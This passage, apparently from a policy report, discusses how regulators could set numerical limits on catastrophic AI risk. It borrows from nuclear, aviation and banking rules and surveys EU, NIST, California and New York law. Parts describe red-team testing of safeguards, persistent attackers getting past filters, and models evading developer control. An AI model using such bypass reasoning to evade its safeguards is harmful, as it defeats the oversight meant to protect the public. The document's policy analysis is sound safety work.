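Regulators also need to be competent. Koessler and colleagues warn that checking whether a company has met a risk threshold takes a lot of effort and expertise, and may require the regulator to make its own estimates. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about terrorists and about weaknesses in, say, the water supply.

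Weak state capacity is a serious problem, but it does not justify letting companies set the limit again. A regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators, and can use accredited outside testers. Schuett and colleagues' experts rated having accredited third parties verify whether a system exceeds a threshold at 1.28. A small agency could supervise such testers more easily than repeat all their work, though it would still need staff who could recognize a bad test.

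### How other industries arrived at their numbers

Behrens and Özcan give two American limits for nuclear reactors. The chance of damage to the reactor core should stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in 1 million. A plant that barely met the core damage limit would therefore need a containment building that failed in no more than 1 in 100 such accidents.

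In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the NRC said that people living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of their risk of dying in other accidents. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident, so the goal came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC had also compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor.

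Behrens and Özcan describe the reactor figures as levels that operators must demonstrate. But Koessler and colleagues quote the NRC saying that it uses its safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements. On their account, the goals mainly guide the people who write the rules, and operators follow those rules day to day. This is a useful model for AI, because a tester can check a specific safeguard much more easily than they can verify a tiny probability.

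The best-known tolerance is in aviation, where guidance that the Federal Aviation Administration issued in 1988 states that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once per billion flight hours. Europe's guidance on the equivalent rule traces this limit to the historical record, in which large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident caused by system failure per 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and allotted each one a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

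Campos and colleagues present aviation's limit as one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. But the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so their version makes aviation look about a hundred times stricter than it is. Anyone who borrows a limit from another industry should check what it applies to.

Britain has limits for single accidents that kill many people. In 2001, its Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was above 1 in 5,000 a year. For evidence of how much risk society had been prepared to tolerate, the agency used earlier studies of Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical plants on the Thames.

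From a survey of regulators, Koessler and colleagues report British and Swiss limits on the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain treats a chance above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1 million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 100 billion.

The 100,000-fold difference between the Swiss and British limits probably overstates how much more cautious the Swiss are. The British limit covers a whole transport activity, while the Swiss one covers a single installation or stretch of tunnel, and a country can have thousands of those. The Swiss also have a stronger aversion to large accidents. Their limit becomes a hundred times stricter for every tenfold rise in deaths, while the British one becomes ten times stricter.

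Banking regulators' reasoning fits AI well, although they don't set an explicit probability of failure. Since the 2008 financial crisis, they have required the largest banks to hold extra capital, which absorbs losses before a bank fails. Under the international rules, the surcharge runs from 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets and rises with the damage the bank's failure would do to the financial system.

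*Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge* (2015) explains the Federal Reserve's capital rule for the largest banks. The rule tries to make the expected damage from a giant bank's failure equal to that from a smaller reference bank's failure. If the giant's failure would do five times as much damage, the giant should hold enough capital to make failure a fifth as likely. The required safety therefore keeps rising with the harm to others, whereas a self-interested developer stops adding safeguards once a disaster is large enough to ruin it, however many people would die.

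### Choosing a number for AI

*Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used risk limits from other industries to suggest one for AI. For events that kill 1,000 or more people, it suggested a maximum annual probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion. Many industries also have a "broadly acceptable" level, at which a company needn't reduce the risk further, and IAPS found that this was generally about 100 times lower than the maximum. IAPS thought the thresholds in Anthropic's policy at the time probably allowed more risk than these ranges.

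The top of the range is a million times the bottom. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 1 percent. At 1 in 10 billion a year, the average wait for one would be more than twice the present age of the Earth. Some of this spread comes from comparing limits on different things, as the British and Swiss limits show. IAPS wanted a government or industry body to standardize the thresholds, which would at least make companies use the same units.

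As an example rather than a recommendation, a regulator could set a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole AI sector. This is toward the lenient end of the range, but the regulator could defend it as ten times stricter than the British limit for dangerous cargo.

The tolerance must include a limit on deaths from single events. Many regulators also limit each person's risk of death, often to 1 in 1 million a year, but that limit alone would still allow a catastrophe. If AI exposed all 8 billion people on Earth to that risk, it would kill 8,000 people a year on average. A single event every 125 years that killed a million people would produce the same average without exceeding anyone's individual limit.

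The limit also has to get stricter as the death toll rises. Otherwise, a developer could treat a disaster with 10 million deaths as no worse than one with 1,000. Under the British method, the limit of 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths would become 1 in 100 million for a million deaths. Under the Swiss method, it would become 1 in 100 billion. Someone has to choose between these methods, because testing can't determine which to use.

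Koessler and colleagues found that regulators usually choose a level of risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life (such as driving), copying limits from other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study gave mild and nearly equal support to copying other industries (0.61), cost-benefit analysis (0.59) and expert opinion (0.63). They were neutral about inferring a limit from everyday behavior (−0.02). Driving is a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk to accept, because drivers choose the risk themselves.

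Cost-benefit analysis is harder for AI than for most industries. Maritime regulators used airlines' revenue to measure aviation's benefit, calculated that benefit for each death aviation risks, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue misses many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. If AI companies keep only 2 percent of the value they create, which is Nordhaus's average for innovators, this method would understate the benefits about fiftyfold and could produce a risk limit that is much too strict.

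British regulators use two limits for risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, and one below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose AI's chance of causing $10 trillion of damage is 1 in 1 million a year, which falls between the two limits. The expected loss is $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk saves $5 million a year, so developers would have to buy it if it cost $5 million, and probably if it cost $10 million, but not if it cost $500 million. This rule keeps developers improving their safeguards after they have met the upper limit. Critics call it vague, and "grossly disproportionate" does leave room for argument.

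In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) deal with uncertainty by adding a margin of safety. If estimates of a risk could be ten times too low, for instance, a developer might have to aim for 1 in 1 million to stay under 1 in 100,000. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, and offer theirs as a template for regulators and companies to adapt.

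Their definition of intolerable risk also covers much more than deaths. It includes large-scale discrimination, economic loss and unwelcome changes in society's values, which may build up over years without any single disaster. A limit on events with 1,000 deaths would miss nearly all of these harms. That is a fair reason to have other rules as well, but combining these harms with deaths in a single number would be a mistake, because people disagree even more about how to measure them.

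A drafter also has to say which deaths count. Someone might use a model to design a weapon this year and release the weapon three years from now. If the limit covers only harm within 12 months of an assessment, the developer could leave those deaths out. Koessler and colleagues note that the limit may need to cover the whole world, because the companies sell their services nearly everywhere. They suggest that a limit could cover harm to users and harm by criminals, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

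### Dividing the limit among models

A developer must know its own share of a sector limit before it can apply it. If 20 frontier models are in use and the regulator divides the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year equally among them, each model may have at most a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a catastrophe each year.

These shares keep the total within the limit even if the models' failures are linked. The chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is at most the sum of the individual chances, which is 20 × 1/2,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. It is that high only if no two models would ever fail in the same year. If the same flaw made all 20 fail together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 2 million, though the catastrophe might be much larger.

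If the five developers in the earlier example all reported their marginal risk, the sum would be zero. To prevent this, the regulator should attribute a catastrophe to every model that gave substantial help in causing it, even if another model could have given the same help.

Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, but they warn against including competitors' expected models in the baseline. A baseline without frontier models avoids the problem. They also want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

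If a regulator limits the risk from each unit but not the total, the total risk can grow with the industry. The United States has more than 90 nuclear power reactors. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, the country would have about a 1 in 100 chance of at least one such accident each year. The number of AI models could double in a year, so a regulator dividing a total limit among them would have to cut each model's share or reserve some of the limit for new ones.

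Equal shares for each model would also tempt a company to release two similar models instead of one. Dividing the limit equally among developers would prevent this, but would give a company with one small model the same share as a company with ten large ones. No rule is perfect, and the companies would lobby hard over which one is chosen.

A regulator could also divide the limit by type of danger. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in 1 million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three. The total hardly changed, but a combined limit lets a company accept a little more of one danger if it reduces another. An AI developer could use the same freedom to spend its safety budget where it reduces risk most. A regulator might still want a separate limit for biological weapons,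 so that a developer could not use a doubtful estimate of some other risk to excuse a dangerous model.

### From a probability to a test

The most direct way to test a share of 1 in 2 million would be to run the models and wait for a catastrophe. If a model's yearly chance of causing one is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. A tester can be 95 percent confident that the true chance is no higher than p once that figure falls to 0.05, which takes about 3/p years without a catastrophe. For a share of 1 in 2 million, that is 6 million model-years. Twenty models would need 300,000 years, and a catastrophe during the test could kill 1,000 people.

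Testers therefore need indirect evidence. They can break the route to a disaster into steps and study each one, as engineers do for nuclear plants. Take a single route, in which someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, and suppose for simplicity that it is the only one. All the figures here are invented:

- Someone makes a serious attempt with this model once every five years, a chance of 1 in 5 each year.
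- 1 in 100 attackers gets past the model's safeguards.
- The model's help carries 1 in 50 of those attackers to a working weapon.
- 1 in 80 of these weapons kills 1,000 people or more.

The product is 1 in 2 million, so this model only just meets its share. The safeguards step is now small enough to test. If 300 skilled testers played the attacker and none got past the safeguards, the developer could be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 in 100 similar attackers would.

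This is also how a risk threshold becomes a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose defining the acceptable risk, mapping the routes to harm, and then finding the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable. In the example, if the safeguards stop 99 attackers in 100, the model reaches its capability threshold when 1 in 50 of the remaining attackers could build a working weapon with its help. Researchers could estimate this success rate by giving novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help.

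Campos and colleagues express the same relationship as pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a biology test, shows how dangerous the model has become. A key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that get past its filters, shows how well the safeguards work. The tolerance and the key risk indicator together determine the required level of protection.

| Attackers the model could carry to a working weapon | Most attackers who may get past the safeguards | Failure-free trials needed to show it |
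|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |

Developers can do much of this work, including mapping the routes to harm and choosing thresholds, before they finish training a model. Campos and colleagues expect capabilities to be the main thing a developer can adjust, because few safeguards exist for the worst risks. If nobody can build filters that stop 2,499 of every 2,500 attackers, the developer has to make the model less capable of helping attackers or keep it off the market.

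The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates for each step. Attackers can try more than once. If a filter independently stops 99.75 percent of single attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 53 percent chance of getting through at least once, so the tests have to measure persistent attackers rather than single messages. The steps may also be connected, because people clever enough to beat the safeguards are probably better than average in a laboratory. If they were ten times as likely as other attackers to make a working weapon, the risk would be ten times the permitted share.

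The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, considers estimates like these too unreliable. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has little such history and may fail in new ways, so the group prefers capability thresholds until better methods exist.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a stronger objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters can usually get a probability from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither exists for human extinction from AI, so a precise figure makes a guess look scientific.

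The objection was about extinction. Researchers have better evidence about disasters with 1,000 deaths, since epidemics, terrorist attacks and industrial accidents have all killed that many people. But nobody has a good record of AI causing such disasters, so the objection still has a lot of force. A method that all 20 developers share could be wrong for all of them. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the method has missed some route to disaster and that, if it has, the sector's true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. That possibility alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year, and uses up the entire limit.

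Capability thresholds have the same problem, because they also imply an accepted chance of disaster, even if nobody writes it down. A rough number at least lets outsiders see that a company has assumed, say, one serious attack every five years, and argue that it should have assumed five a year.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose honest estimates of a model's risk run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million a year. A developer that must prove the risk is under 1 in 2 million may never be able to release the model, whereas almost every model will pass if the regulator must prove that the risk is higher. Schuett and colleagues' experts were neutral, at 0.00, on a rule banning deployment of any model that exceeded a risk threshold.

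Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them until risk estimates improve. For example, an estimate over the limit could oblige a company to notify the regulator or run more tests. For now, the most practical approach is probably to use the risk threshold when writing capability thresholds and safeguards, and then enforce those strictly. A developer could still dispute the assumptions when the rules were written, but it couldn't change them after seeing its own test results.

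Private-sector experts supported this approach less than others did. On average, they rated the idea that capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds at −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. They may be more aware of how poor the estimates are, or they may not want the resulting limits.

Companies also have an obvious reason to produce low risk estimates, and Schuett and colleagues' experts rated the concern that companies would play down risks at 1.44. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, producing more of it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust the answer to get the model under the limit. Someone still has to choose the steps and multiply the results, and that person should not work for the developer.

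### Rivals abroad and the search for common limits

A country that sets a strict limit may worry that its companies will fall behind foreign ones that face no limit. The dangerous model would then come from abroad, and the country would have lost the industry without gaining much safety. A Swiss tunnel accident mostly harms people in Switzerland, but an epidemic that starts with a foreign AI model can spread anywhere.

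A national limit can still do some good. A government can apply it to every model that companies sell in its market, wherever they trained it, so a developer that wants American or European customers would have to comply. The limit would not stop an attacker in another country from using a model without the safeguards. But in Gan's race model, one lab that slowed down alone still cut the risk by 18 percentage points, so a limit does not have to be worldwide to help. The American public also seems willing to accept somewhat slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of other countries.

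A common limit would work better, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been asking for something close to one. In September 2026, he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he urged countries to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

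The next day, he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because "we acted to hold their makers to account". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

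A common baseline could include a number, but Guterres has not proposed one. Starting with shared tests may be easier, because countries that disagree about an acceptable risk can still agree on how to measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. Behrens and Özcan describe a similar arrangement in nuclear energy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency sets general safety standards and national regulators choose their own limits. France's limit for core damage, for example, is ten times stricter than the American one. Letting each country choose its own limit would probably be too loose for the worst AI risks, because people everywhere would depend on the country with the weakest limit.

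The companies also disagree about whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, while other AI leaders have called for a slowdown.

Some governments and companies have already made a smaller agreement. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

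## Writing duties to society into standards and law

Countries have not yet agreed on a common limit, but drafters can already write duties to the public into guidance, standards and statutes. The table lists the main options roughly in order of strength, from a sentence of advice to an outright ban. Under the laws now in force, companies still make the first decision about how much harm is acceptable.

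| Option | What it requires | Who enforces it | Who sets the acceptable level of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger voluntary guidance | Whatever its authors recommend | Nobody | The authors, if companies follow them |
| European risk management standard (draft) | Set criteria for acceptable risk and meet them | National authorities, through the AI Act | The company |
| Duty to publish a policy (California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act) | Publish a safety policy and follow it | State attorneys general | The company |
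| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The European Commission | The company, unless the Commission objects |
| Duty of reasonable care (California's vetoed SB 1047) | Take the precautions a careful developer would take | Attorney general and courts | A court |
| Ban on unreasonable risk (RAISE Act as first passed) | Do not release a model that creates such a risk | Attorney general and courts | A court |
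| Prohibition (Sanders-Casar bill) | Do not build certain systems | Federal government | Congress |

### Amending voluntary guidance

Since 2012, a NIST guide to assessing risks to information systems has included a scale for rating harm to the organization, individuals, other organizations and "the Nation". The scale has five levels, from very low to very high. An event is rated "high" if it could have a severe or catastrophic effect and "very high" if it could have several such effects.

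Barrett and colleagues kept this scale almost word for word in their recommendations for the AI RMF, with two additions. They extended "the Nation" to "the Nation or society as a whole", and they listed factors that could lead to catastrophe for society:

- The same weakness could make AI systems fail together in several essential services, such as power and hospitals.
- Small harms could build up or combine across a society, such as one bias repeated in millions of decisions.
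- The system could have many dangerous uses that its designers never intended, or could help to improve AI itself.
- The designers could give the system a badly specified goal, such as a crude short-term measure of what they really want.

A team can look for these factors before it can estimate any probability. Barrett and colleagues also advise organizations not to ignore a scenario just because nobody can measure it yet, to consider effects beyond the next year, and to report risk factors to people outside the organization.

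The scale is still a poor measure of catastrophe. Three of its four examples of a severe or catastrophic effect are the organization's own losses: being unable to perform a primary function, suffering major damage to its assets, or losing a lot of money. The fourth is death or life-threatening injury, so a single death can rate "high". A disaster that killed 10,000 people and one that killed 10 million would both rate "very high", much as they look alike in a risk register. Barrett and colleagues allow organizations to use numerical estimates instead, and a drafter could add a level for each tenfold rise in deaths. But even a perfect rating doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

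In their *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), Barrett and other UC Berkeley researchers accepted that the framework would not prescribe a risk tolerance, because tolerance depends on context, including regulation. They asked NIST to keep its advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present. They also wanted organizations to plan a response to every risk they identify, not only "the most significant risks".

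NIST kept the draft's advice that developers stop until risks could be "sufficiently mitigated", but changed "mitigated" to "managed" in the final version. NIST's list of possible responses to a risk includes transferring it and accepting it, so a developer could argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk by insuring against it, or by having its board accept it, without making the catastrophe less likely. On the other request, NIST asks in the final framework for responses only to risks that the organization considers a high priority.

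An author who wanted to take the choice of tolerance away from the organization could replace NIST's passage with a clause like this one:

An organization should not set its own tolerance for risk of harm to people outside it. It should not deploy a model, use it internally or continue to develop it unless it has good evidence that the model's yearly chance of contributing substantially to an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below [1 in 2 million], or below any stricter legal limit. The limit falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. The organization should count every death in full, even if it would not have to pay for the death or another organization's model could have given the same help. An assessor that the organization did not choose and cannot dismiss should check the evidence.

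Each phrase has a purpose:

- **"People outside the organization"** leaves the organization free to take chances with its own money and servers.
- **"Use it internally or continue to develop it"** covers unreleased models, which could escape the developer's control or fall into a thief's hands.
- **"Without good evidence"** puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the evidence is unclear, the model has to wait.
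- **"Contributing substantially"** covers a model that supplied a crucial step in making a weapon, but not one that corrected the attacker's spelling.
- **"1,000 or more deaths"** limits the clause to societal-scale catastrophes. Smaller harms need other rules.
- **"[1 in 2 million]"** is in brackets because a legislature or regulator should choose the number. This one is the share of each of 20 models in the earlier example of a limit for the whole sector.
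- **"Any stricter limit in law"** lets a regulator tighten the limit without waiting for a new edition of the framework.
- **"Falls tenfold"** is the British method for large accidents.
- **"Whether or not it would have to pay"** makes the organization count losses far larger than its own worth.
- **"Another organization's model"** rules out the marginal-risk argument.
- **"Neither chose nor can dismiss"** stops the organization from shopping for a lenient assessor.

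Even if NIST adopted the clause, it would be voluntary guidance, and somebody else would have to appoint the assessors. But voluntary guidance can gain legal weight. Barrett and colleagues note that courts or insurers may expect companies to show reasonable use of the AI RMF as part of due care. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, already gives a defense in some cases to a company that finds its own violation while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile. At present, the guidance's legal weight could help a company defend a risk tolerance it chose itself. If the framework included the model clause, a plaintiff could point out that the company had exceeded the recommended limit.

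### A European standard with no acceptable level

The European Union can turn a technical standard into something close to law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafted a new standard, prEN 18228, in response to criticism that international standards protected organizations rather than people. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) states that the standard is not for managing the risks that organizations face. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, and covers health, safety and fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or infrastructure counts when it can affect any of these.

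A provider following the draft first sets a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable and uses it to derive criteria for each residual risk and for all of them together. The provider then follows the usual cycle of estimating risks and adding safeguards, which covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse and continues after the product goes on sale.

The draft requires objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices, takes the same approach. This is stricter than letting managers accept whatever risk they find, because providers must write down their criteria and support them with evidence, though two providers can still write different criteria.

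If software wrongly fails 1 in 200 good candidates for a university, a provider that set its limit at 1 in 1,000 would have to improve it, while one that set its limit at 1 in 100 could sell it unchanged. The second provider might have trouble justifying its limit if competitors' software makes fewer errors, because the draft tells providers to consider the state of the art, meaning what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice". But if software across the industry wrongly fails 1 in 100, the same limit would look normal.

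Article 9 of the AI Act leaves the same gap, because it requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable" without saying who makes that judgment. For most high-risk systems, the provider also assesses its own compliance, although national authorities can investigate later.

The standard is not yet finished. The drafters completed a version in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. DIN, Germany's standards body, took comments on a German and English version until 11 November, according to its *AI Risk Management* (2026).

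It may already be too late to include acceptable levels in the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional fast track for the AI standards. If the enquiry succeeds, members skip the usual formal vote, and the committee saves members' comments for the next version.

A failed vote would not necessarily delay the standard for long. A companion standard on quality management failed its first enquiry and drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reported. CEN and CENELEC still adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists it as the only AI standard to have reached that stage. Missing standards were one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk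 systems, which now take effect in December 2027 and August 2028.

On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters here because the drafters are making more than a technical decision when they decide who may choose the acceptable level of risk.

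The draft standard prEN 18228 covers AI systems such as the grading software, so even a perfect version would not be enough for frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, according to European Parliament Research.

### Europe's duties on frontier developers

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, safety or society as a whole. Developers must test these models, including by attacking their safeguards, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

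Unlike NIST's guidance, Article 55 creates a duty to society, because harm counts whether or not the developer suffers from it. But the duty is to European society, since the article refers to risks "at Union level". It also does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. A developer that signs it divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, explains how the tiers show whether the risk is acceptable, and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. The developer may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or withhold the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta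 refused.

The developer still sets the risk tiers, as it does in the companies' own frameworks, but a signatory has to justify its criteria to a regulator and can't drop the rule about acceptable risk without leaving the code. Leaving would not remove the legal duty. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the code also informs how the Commission judges the alternative measures that non-signatories take. GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, which makes their results hard to compare.

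The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a provider to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Clear roles make it less likely that nobody is responsible for a dangerous decision. But a provider can fill every role and still choose a risk tolerance that the public would reject.

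The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, including the withdrawal of a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August. Requesting information is an early step in enforcement, which will be harder when a company calls a risk acceptable and the office disagrees.

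Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the office is enforcing the law using definitions that providers partly wrote. She points out that a safety claim depends on choices such as what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and that companies don't have to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without telling companies how to choose. The taxonomy would help the office find a risk tolerance that is too lax, but the office would still have to be willing to reject it.

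### What California and New York gave up

California's legislature passed a bill with a stronger duty, SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

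Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which replaced the duty of care with a duty of transparency.

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the dangers the law lists, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also follow their frameworks,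 avoid false or misleading statements about these risks, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines the harm but not how much risk of it is acceptable. A developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This procedure allows changes such as Anthropic's July 2026 rewrite of its research automation threshold.

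Another weakness is that a company can benefit from unclear wording when it writes the rules it must follow, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

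New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act follows California's approach and no longer contains the ban.

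New York kept some stricter rules. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and can face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, the developer decides how much catastrophic risk its published framework allows.

### One release under three kinds of duty

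In the earlier example, the developer's model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 10,000 people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $10 million a year. A better filter, which no competitor uses, would reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000 and so prevent $9 million of expected harm a year.

| Duty | If the filter costs $3 million a year | If the filter costs $20 million a year |
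|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy and follow it | May release without the filter | May release without the filter |
| Take reasonable care | Must add the filter | Can probably release without the filter |
| Create no unreasonable risk | Must add the filter, and may still have to withhold the model | Must add the filter or withhold the model, if a court finds a 1 in 10,000 chance unreasonable |

Under the duty to publish, a company that skips the filter breaks the law only if its policy promised the filter or it misled people about the risk, whatever the filter costs. Even then, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is less than the filter would cost for a year, though several violations and bad publicity could cost the company much more.

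The reasonable care standard concerns the company's conduct. American courts sometimes apply a test from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, a careful company would buy a filter that prevents $9 million of expected harm if it cost $3 million, but not if it cost $20 million. Unlike the company's own calculation, the test includes all 10,000 deaths, even if the company could not pay for them.

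A ban on unreasonable risk applies to the danger that remains. A developer can't defend itself by showing that the filter was too expensive, because it could also choose not to release the model. But "unreasonable" is ambiguous. With the filter, the expected harm is $1 million a year, and a court that weighed this against $500 million of benefits to the public would probably allow the release. Under the model clause above, the limit for 10,000 deaths is 1 in 20 million, so the same risk would be 200 times the limit. A legislature that doesn't define "unreasonable" leaves the courts to choose between these answers.

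### Prohibiting some systems outright

When a legislature prohibits something, it sets the risk tolerance itself, at zero for whatever the law covers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

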